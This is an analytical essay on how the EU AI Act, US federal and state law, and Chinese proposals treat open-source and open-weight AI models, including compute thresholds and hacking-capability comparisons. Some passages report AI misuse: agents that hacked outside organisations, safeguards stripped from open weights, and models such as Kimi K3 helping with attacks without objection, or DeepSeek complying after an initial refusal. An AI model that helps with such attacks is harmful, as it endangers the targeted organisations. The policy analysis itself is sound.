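The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems, including a separate open-source provision for each. A model is the trained network, while a system is a product built around it, such as a chat application or a program that ranks job applicants.

Article 2(12), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, with large exceptions. The Act still applies to systems that are high-risk, do something Article 5 prohibits, or fall under Article 50, which covers chatbots and AI-generated media, among other things. The law firm Orrick calls the exemption "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024). It mostly covers systems that would have faced few requirements anyway. For example, if a hospital turned its readmission model into a tool for deciding patients' treatment, the system would probably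 be high-risk, whatever licence the hospital chose.

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) concern general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems by other companies. These articles exempt open-source models from only certain duties, and the rest of the Act still applies to them. A company that publishes both a model's weights and a chat application has to consider the rules for models and the rules for AI systems separately. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* notes that some open-source tools are also exempt.

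In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which affected systems much more than models. The omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It also prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, with effect from 2 December 2026. The open-source exemption for systems, in Article 2(12), doesn't cover prohibited systems, so someone who offers a modified copy of Stable Diffusion for generating such material can't rely on its open licence. The official text, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, marks no changes to the article containing the exemption for models (European Commission, *Article 53*).

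### The duties lifted and the duties kept

| Duty | Who gets the information or help | Exempt open-source models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, covering how the developer trained and tested the model and the results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Lifted |
| Information about the model's capabilities and limits | Companies that build it into their systems | Lifted |
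| An authorised representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | The AI Office and national authorities | Lifted |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Copyright holders, indirectly | Kept |
| A summary of the training content | The public | Kept |

Under Article 54, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the developer has met its duties, keeps the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. A representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why.

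The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect website owners' refusals to let developers train on their content. Exempt developers must still cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

The Act doesn't require developers to publish any of the documentation that the exemption waives, so academics and journalists lose little directly, while regulators and companies that build on a model lose more. Developers must publish only the training-data summary, and this requirement also applies to open-source developers.

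The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains what the summary must contain. Developers fill in a compulsory template, starting with general information about the model and the types and approximate amounts of training content. They then list their data sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, data from users and synthetic data. For scraped websites, they name their crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10% of domains. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The final part of the template covers copyright and the removal of illegal content.

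A large company that scraped two million domains has to list 200,000 of them, while a small company that scraped the same domains has to list only 1,000. A national newspaper's website would probably be on the longer list and perhaps on the shorter one, but a novelist's small personal site would probably not be on either. The lists don't identify individual pages, so an auditor couldn't use them to find out whether a model was trained on the questions in a particular test. The OSAID requires much more detailed information about training data.

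Developers must publish the training-data summary by the time they release the model and update it if they train the model on more data. For models released before 2 August 2025, they have until 2 August 2027, and they may leave gaps if they explain why they can't fill them. Before enforcement began, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that Hugging Face had published detailed templates, while leading commercial developers had described their data only in broad terms.

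### The two compute thresholds

The exemption is useful only for models between two sizes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that only plays chess doesn't count, however much computing its training took. A developer whose model isn't general-purpose has none of the duties in the table, so it doesn't need the exemption.

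The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which ends the exemption. The developer then has all the duties in the table, and must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. Developers can contest the classification, and the Commission can put a smaller model in the stricter class.

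The rule of thumb of six operations per weight (or parameter) for each token gives an estimate of the total:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Roughly two of the six operations go into making a prediction and the other four into calculating how to adjust the weight. For two models trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴, below the limit
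- 405 billion parameters: 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵, above it

With that much data, the exemption is relevant to models with about 1.1 billion to 111 billion parameters. A developer can't avoid the limit by splitting training into stages, because the Act counts the total across all stages.

Some of the most open models are too small to need the exemption. OPEN-1B, whose training anyone can replay exactly, took about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations. The largest Olmicro model took roughly 9.5 × 10²², which is too close to the lower threshold to tell from the formula whether the model is above or below it. The Commission raised this threshold after a consultation because several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and non-profits that trained them only for research.

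Under the guidelines, anyone who modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Their duties then cover only their changes. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, reaching that threshold would mean fine-tuning on more than 5 trillion tokens, which almost nobody does. But if they don't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold falls to a third of 10²³ operations, or about 79 billion tokens for the same model. An exempt developer doesn't have to document its training, so a company that modifies its model could take on duties it would have avoided had it known the original figure.

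### What the Commission counts as open source

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so developers have good reason to follow them. The guidelines contain tests for the licence, payment and what the developer has made public.

A qualifying licence gives people four rights:

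- **Access.** Anyone interested can obtain the model without paying. The developer may verify users for security, but may not unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country of origin.
- **Use.** The developer doesn't charge for use or restrict it through intellectual property rights.
- **Modification.** Anyone can change the model freely.
- **Distribution.** People can pass on the original or their own version, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the developer.

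The Commission also allows a licence to require anyone who shares the model, or models derived from it, to use the same or comparable terms. But a licence does not qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires separate commercial licences for certain uses. Nor does it qualify if it restricts companies with more than a certain number of users, for example by requiring them to get another licence.

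The modified MIT licence for Kimi K2.5 is harder to classify because its attribution requirement applies only to companies with high revenue. The Commission accepts attribution requirements but objects to restrictions that depend on scale. The clause is probably compatible with the exemption, since large companies don't have to pay or get further permission.

The Commission's position on safety restrictions is not entirely consistent. Its explanation of the right to use a model rules out any restriction except attribution and sharing on similar terms. A few paragraphs later, the Commission lets developers restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be specific, proportionate and based on objective criteria, and must not unfairly target particular groups. A ban on helping people make biological weapons would probably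 qualify. The ban on medical advice in Stable Diffusion's licence is less likely to qualify, because it covers harmless questions about colds as well as dangerous ones about drug doses.

The rule against monetisation comes from Recital 103, not Article 53(2). Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act but don't create duties by themselves. Read literally, this one would deny the exemption to a company that sells technical support for its model. The European Commission's guidelines are more lenient and allow paid support, extensions and premium versions if people can still use the model freely without buying anything. A developer doesn't qualify if it charges commercial users while giving academics free access, makes people buy support to get access, or offers the model only on its own paid or advertising-funded website.

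Collecting personal data can also count as monetisation. The recital makes an exception for data used only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, but the Commission's guidelines limit that exception to security. The guidelines are therefore stricter than the recital on personal data, though they are looser on paid services. If a court followed the recital more closely, many companies that publish weights and sell related services could lose the exemption.

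Finally, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The usage information has to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what others need to integrate it into their own systems. The guidelines don't require developers to publish training code, training data or test results.

EU law and the Open Source Initiative define "open source" differently. The Commission's tests are easier to pass because they require much less material and allow some use restrictions. BigScience's BLOOM can't meet the OSAID because its licence forbids certain uses, but it might qualify for the EU exemption if the Commission considered those restrictions proportionate. A developer that released only weights and a good user guide under the MIT licence would easily pass the Commission's tests.

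### Three releases tested

The results below come from applying the guidelines to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek's R1 and Ai2's Olmo 3.1 32B Think. They are not decisions by the Commission.

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek R1 | Olmo 3.1 32B Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence grants the four rights | No | Yes | Yes |
| No monetisation | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Weights, architecture and usage information are public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
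| Training took less than 10²⁵ operations | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Qualifies for the exemption | No | Yes | Yes |

Llama 4 does not qualify for the exemption because its licence sets a 700-million-user threshold, which closely matches the Commission's example of a disqualifying term. The personal information that Meta collects before a download could also count as monetisation, unless Meta uses it only for security.

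DeepSeek charges for access to its models through an API, but people can also download the weights and run them without paying DeepSeek. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes both channels and reports that most of the company's open weights are under the MIT licence. Under the guidelines, the paid channel would be a problem for the exemption only if there were no other way to get the model.

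DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. The Act counts operations, and inactive parameters don't require any, so the formula should include only the active ones. This gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the limit of 10²⁵. Including all the parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put V3 over the limit. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 would have to use about twice as much compute as V3's own training to take the total over 10²⁵.

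Many large open-weight models now have this design, so a model's total parameter count can be a poor guide to its legal status. Llama 4 Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and would have to be trained on about 98 trillion tokens to reach the limit.

Olmo has 32 billion parameters, so it would take about 52 trillion training tokens to reach the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba used 36 trillion to pretrain Qwen. Olmo would pass the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which applies to general-purpose models, after about 520 billion tokens. It therefore counts as a general-purpose model but falls below the systemic-risk threshold, so Ai2 can benefit from the exemption.

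R1 and Olmo therefore get the same relief, although Ai2 published its training data and code and DeepSeek did not. Ai2 could probably assemble most of the documentation that the exemption waives from what it has already released, while a regulator would learn much more from DeepSeek's. The timing also differs, because R1 is old enough that DeepSeek has until August 2027 to publish its summary.

### The reasoning in recital 102

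EU legislators gave their reasons for the exemption in recital 102, which is available in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*. They expected open-source models to contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. They also wrote that such models "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness" if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. The Commission uses this to explain why the exemption covers transparency duties in particular. The argument can be set out in four steps:

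1. The developer has published the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a free licence.
2. A model released in this way is highly transparent.
3. The developer of a transparent model doesn't need to document it for regulators or for companies that build on it.
4. The law can therefore lift the documentation duties.

The argument depends on using "transparent" in two senses. In step 2, it means that people can obtain and examine the finished model. Step 3 requires that people can find out what the documentation would have covered, including how the developer trained and tested the model and what the results were. Weights don't contain a record of those tests, and Wei and colleagues' detection tests showed that weights aren't a reliable guide to the training data either.

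The legislators accepted part of this objection. *Recital 104* states that an open-source release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law, so they kept the requirements for the copyright policy and the summary. But an open-source release doesn't necessarily reveal the training process or test results either, and neither recital explains why those should be treated differently.

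Open weights make it easier for regulators to investigate a known concern than to learn which concerns the developer already had. Suppose two companies train similar models with 70 billion parameters, and each finds in private tests that its model recommends a dangerous drug dose in 2% of medical conversations. One company sells access through an API, so it has to document its tests and give the AI Office the results on request. The other publishes its weights under the MIT licence and doesn't have to document its tests. The AI Office can download the second model and test it however it likes, but it will probably miss the problem unless someone thinks to test drug doses.

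The argument works better for the information that developers would otherwise give to companies building on their models. These companies mainly need to know what the model can do, where it fails and how to run it, and the developer has to publish this anyway to qualify. They can also test the weights before building a product. But transparency has almost nothing to do with whether a developer needs a representative in the EU. A regulator may understand a model well and still have trouble getting an answer from a company outside the EU.

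The consultancy inno3 argues more broadly in *Open Source and AI* that the Act takes a narrow view of what open source means for AI. This matters because a developer gains nothing extra under these provisions by publishing its data and code.

### The case for the exemption

The strongest defence of the exemption is the cost of complying without it. The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (2024) says that policymakers worried about how the Act would affect open source because many of Europe's more successful AI start-ups had released open models. A small team that gives a model away earns nothing from the companies that use it, but without the exemption it would have to keep documentation up to date for them. A team outside Europe would also have to appoint a representative in the EU. It might instead deny Europeans access to a useful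 model.

This is a good reason to help small developers, but the exemption doesn't depend on size. A company with billions in revenue qualifies on the same terms as a university group if its model stays below the systemic-risk threshold. The monetisation rule doesn't distinguish between them either, since a large company can give away its weights and make money from optional services. Other rules do take size into account, such as the template for the training summary, which lets smaller companies list fewer domains.

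Defenders can also point out that the exemption is limited. It doesn't apply to systemic-risk models, and exempt developers still have to publish the summary, which gives the public some information about the data. They must also answer the Commission's questions. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can fine providers that give misleading information or fail to respond to a formal request. The AI Office could therefore ask an exempt developer about its safety tests, but the developer might never have written up the results, or might have lost them.

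Another defence of the exemption is that outsiders can do some of the regulator's work. EleutherAI argues in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* that open sharing lets academics, developers, regulators and the public understand a model's capabilities and shortcomings. The argument covers software and datasets as well as models, so it supports exempting a release like Olmo much better than exempting weights alone.

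Some developers may provide the missing information voluntarily. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy under which the documentation for each future model will state which risks the company evaluated and why it released the model. But ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full safety analysis for the most capable models. A company can also change a voluntary policy at any time.

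A rule closer to the legislators' reasoning would exempt developers from the technical documentation duty only if they publish an equivalent account of training and testing. Ai2 could meet this condition with little extra effort. DeepSeek would have to publish more about R1 or give the documentation to the AI Office privately on request. The rule would give small developers some more work, so it would make sense to offer them a short template and to keep exempting those with little or no revenue from appointing a representative.

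### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, and the European Commission may later disagree. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce risks. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model's withdrawal or recall, though this would have little effect on copies of the weights that people had already downloaded. The Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it prefers to start with technical discussions with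 developers and use its formal powers when discussion isn't enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose or pose systemic risk, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative. A developer that relies on the open-source exemption could skip the documentation and the representative, but would need to be able to show that its licence, business model and published information meet the conditions.

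As of early December, no decision on an open-weight model had become public. In the first major enforcement case, the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Chang's *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (2026) describes EU tests of Chinese models as part of its cybersecurity work, but these tests don't determine whether the models' developers qualify for the exemption.

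The AI Office has limited staff for checking such claims. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times report that the office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has criticised the Commission's enforcement of the Act as inadequate. The office also has hacking incidents to investigate, so it may not prioritise a missing document from the developer of a medium-sized open model.

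A dispute over the exemption could instead begin with a customer's complaint. Since 31 July, companies that build systems on general-purpose models have been able to use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to report developers that break the rules. Suppose a small German company asks a developer about its model's limitations, and the developer refuses to answer because the model is "open source". If the model's licence requires large companies to get separate permission, the German company could complain that the exemption doesn't apply and that the developer must provide the information. The company would have to give its name and supporting evidence, and the Commission would then have to decide whether the licence was open source under the Act.

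## Open weights as a category of risk

The AI Act exempts some developers from duties because they have published their models' weights, while rules aimed at misuse treat publishing weights as a risk. Those rules depend mostly on whether people can download the weights, and little on the licence, the training data or the code.

### Why the weights are enough

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains why open weights are a concern. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts, strengthen its safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. Users can also remove the safeguards trained into the model. Most people who want to misuse the model don't need the skill to do this themselves, because one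 capable group can post an altered copy for everyone else.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have stopped offering the models itself, but it could not have disabled copies that other people had downloaded.

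Someone who wants to misuse a model needs the weights and enough computing power to run them, but not the training data or code. A model released with only its weights therefore belongs in the same risk category as an equally capable model released with everything. The licence makes little difference either, since Meta's terms didn't stop Chinese military researchers from using Llama 2. On this reasoning, it also doesn't matter whether the developer intended the release, because weights that a thief posts online are just as hard to recall.

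Data and code affect risk in smaller ways. A dataset may contain dangerous documents, and training code can help a competitor build a new model, though few could afford to repeat a leading model's training. Publishing the data can also reduce risk, because outsiders can then check whether the developer filtered out hazardous material. A rule based only on whether a model can be downloaded gives the developer no credit for publishing its data.

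### US federal policy from 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, used the phrase "dual-use foundation models with widely available model weights". It defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. The order gave posting on the internet as an example of "widely available" but did not otherwise define the phrase. It directed the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of releasing such weights, but did not restrict releases.

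In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, reported that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. The Associated Press summarized this advice in the headline *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*, which added "for now at least" (O'Brien, 2024). The report focused on marginal risk, meaning the danger that a release adds to what people could already do with closed models and older tools such as search engines.

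In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that would have required licences to send many countries the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models less capable than the best open-weight one, since a foreign buyer could download something better. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before companies had to comply.

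The exemption made practical sense, because a government can't easily license the export of files that anyone can download. But it also meant that a developer with a very powerful model could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing the weights, a step nobody can undo.

The Trump administration's policy began as encouragement. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) praises open models because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, and businesses and governments can keep sensitive data on their own machines. It adds that academic research often relies on both weights and training data. Most of the models it promotes, however, come without the training data. According to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, the recommendations included meetings, again run by the NTIA, to help smaller businesses adopt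 open models, and more computing power for academics and start-ups.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, regulate the developers of the largest models. Neither law exempts open models or puts them in a separate class.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵, so a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

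The law's definition of "deploy" covers open releases. It includes making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and a developer that posts its weights invites people to do all four. That developer must therefore publish the same transparency report as one that sells access through an API. The law makes one sensible allowance for open releases, requiring large developers to describe how they prevent theft only for weights they haven't released.

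The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined deployment in much the same way. It also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only for models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs, if the original was a frontier model and the new model's compute cost more than $5 million. An open-weight developer could therefore have been covered without coming near 10²⁶ operations. The governor signed the Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law more closely.

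Both laws may be short-lived. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

### The 2026 dispute over restrictions

Federal officials grew more wary of open-weight models when Chinese ones came close to matching the best American ones. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had already considered blocking access to Chinese models in 2025. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and officials reportedly discussed trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order aimed at open models.

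Companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are difficult to trace, but they oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reports that none of the original 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Commercial interest does not fully explain the letter's support, however, since Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed within days. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatory companies by early August.

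Anthropic did not sign the letter. Two days before it, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including administration adviser David Sacks, replied that the resulting rules could entrench the largest companies. On 27 July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement denying that the company had ever advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and pointed out that stopping legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and accepts that this would work only if China took part.

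The Open Source Initiative argues in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that if the United States cut off access to Chinese weights, the models would still circulate everywhere else, but American researchers and government evaluators would be less able to examine them. It also expects start-ups to bear most of the cost, because they would have to buy access from the same companies that warn about open models. These arguments are persuasive against a ban on using the models, but much less so against testing a model before its developer releases it, because testing wouldn't hide anything from American researchers.

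Some analysts who take the security risks seriously also oppose a ban. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that users can often strip out safeguards and that there is no "kill switch", but argues that a ban would leave the world market to Chinese developers. Hedlin instead wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American laboratories that deliver open models meeting set standards for safety and performance. Khawam thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The Constitution may also limit regulation. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme in case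 they do.

So far the administration has not restricted open models. In August it showed companies a voluntary framework under which developers submit advanced models for government review before release. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told the industry they might extend the framework to open weights. The text was still unpublished in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

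This arrangement reverses the reasoning behind the risk category, because the government reviews models that their developers could still withdraw but not models that nobody can. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the exclusion seems to cover the models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A voluntary American scheme would probably not have reached these companies, but it could have covered American open-weight developers.

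By November officials were considering a milder measure. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It would apply to Airbnb, for example, whose customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb said it runs the few Chinese models it uses only through approved American providers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said risks remain even with such providers. Reuters could not establish whether the plan was gaining support.

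This proposal concerns a model's country of origin more than its openness. Similarly, a bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Neither that bill nor the Senate draft seems to have become law by early December, and no federal rule restricts the release or use of open weights as such. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

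### A Chinese proposal for lower thresholds

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Its only criterion for an open-weight model is that the public can download the weights. It discusses the OSAID and the Model Openness Framework only as ways of describing how much else a developer has shared. It also describes both as treating openness as a spectrum, which is wrong about the OSAID, since the OSI defends it as a threshold.

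Concordia AI and Z.ai cover only general-purpose models that approach or match the current frontier in areas such as hacking and biology, to avoid burdening the many smaller open projects. They consider misuse and accidents but leave out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

Their central recommendation is that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. A closed model's developer can reasonably judge the model as customers will use it, with its safeguards and monitoring in place, whereas an open model's developer has to consider the most that a well-resourced group could do with it after modifying it. The open model's developer also can't choose who uses it, so it becomes available to hobbyists and hostile governments at the same time.

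Suppose a company scores models from 0 to 100 on hacking ability and won't release any model that would give the public access to capability above 60. A closed model could score 65 in internal tests and still be acceptable if its safeguards reliably limited customers to 50. An open model that scores 50 on release might reach 65 after someone modifies it. If modification typically adds 15 points, the company should not publish the weights of any model that scores above 45.

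Concordia AI and Z.ai don't provide figures like these, and estimating the added points is the hard part. They acknowledge that tests of how durable safeguards are can mislead reviewers. They also make the threshold depend on society's resilience, such as its cyber defences, so the same model could be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable the next. This is reasonable, but it gives a developer that wants to publish a model plenty of room to argue for releasing it.

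The decision itself has three possible outcomes:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable even for likely modified versions | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further protection | Releases in stages, or only to vetted users, or through an API |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological threats | Suspends the release |

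For a closed model in the yellow zone, the developer can check customers' identities and filter their requests. It loses these controls when it publishes the weights, so Concordia AI and Z.ai put the precautions before release. Z.ai reportedly did this with GLM-5.3 in August, letting vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widening access, and publishing the weights only after finishing its safety tests. If a developer moves a model into the red zone after publishing its weights, it can no longer suspend access to the model.

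The framework is voluntary, but its recommendation for caution is notable because it would delay Z.ai's own releases.

### Chinese standards and drafts

China has no comprehensive AI law. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, addresses open source in its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. According to Concordia AI and Z.ai, the committee asks model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities of downloading a model, and specify prohibited uses. These recommendations are not legally binding. A developer that followed them by writing the prohibited uses into its licence would fail the OSAID.

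Other Chinese proposals are more favourable to open source. Drafts of an AI law that legal scholars circulated in 2024 would have reduced liability for providers of free, open-source AI who met certain safety conditions. The commerce ministry's October 2026 proposal, reported by Brand and Lambert, would automatically approve the sharing of open-source technologies abroad. Like the American export rule of January 2025, it would control closed models more strictly than open ones, even though closed models are easier to withdraw.

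### How far open weights trail in hacking

To judge the risk from open-weight models, a government needs to know how capable they are compared with closed ones. AISI compared the two on hacking, using two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need over ten years' experience in cybersecurity. The second used simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish without help. Attacking one of these, a company network with about 20 machines, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

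| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model, short tasks | Comparable closed model, simulated company network | Cost of one attempt on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

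AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025. They were also cheaper than the two Opus models, which each cost about $85 per attempt. Safeguards rarely interfered with the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task but usually complied when the testers asked again.

The estimated lag applies only to hacking, and the real gap may be slightly smaller because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. AISI places less weight on the network results because they come from only a few simulations, which lacked the active defenders a real company might have.

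It is also a poor guide to the next model. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came after the closed models in the table, were unusually large advances in April 2026. With the same lag, an open-weight model would have caught up between August and November, but AISI warned against assuming that it would. A later joint test with the US agency CAISI supports the warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser, but much worse than the leading American models. Kimi K3 also helped with the attacks without objecting.

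### Added risk and wider scrutiny

Publishing weights increases danger only if it lets people do harm they otherwise couldn't. A model far behind the frontier adds little risk because similar tools already exist. When an open model is close to the frontier, defenders have had only a few months to use the best closed models before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards.

Whether a few months is enough depends on the threat. A software company that learns of a flaw can often fix it in that time, though its customers may be slow to install the fix. Amodei argues that biology is different, because developing and distributing a defence against a pandemic virus takes years at best. The July letter's claim that open models help defenders is therefore more plausible for hacking than for biological weapons. Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply includes measurements of whether attackers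 or defenders gain more, and the answer may change as models improve.

The OSI cites earlier research that found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. Customers who can fine-tune closed models through an API have sometimes overridden their safeguards, but a company that discovers this can close the account. The tests of Kimi K3 make it hard to argue that this difference between open and closed models is unimportant for hacking.

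Open weights also bring a substantial benefit by allowing scrutiny, such as the tests of GLM-5.2 by AISI and CAISI. But finding a fault doesn't repair it. The provider of a closed model can correct the fault for every customer at once, while the developer of an open one can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Public scrutiny therefore does more to improve later models and warn people about current ones than to contain a dangerous model already in circulation.

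Releasing a model's weights can't be undone. For the few models near the frontier in dangerous fields, this favours testing before release by outside auditors with full access, though independent researchers and small companies then have to wait. For the far larger number of less capable models, the benefits of release probably outweigh the added risk. But Concordia AI and Z.ai caution that many small increases in risk can add up even if each release looks harmless.

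Most of the risk comes from the weights, so once a developer has decided to publish them, adding the training data and code usually makes misuse only slightly easier. But a rule based only on whether people can download the weights gives developers no reason to publish the data and code, which auditors need.

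## Regulatory relief as a reason to label a model open source

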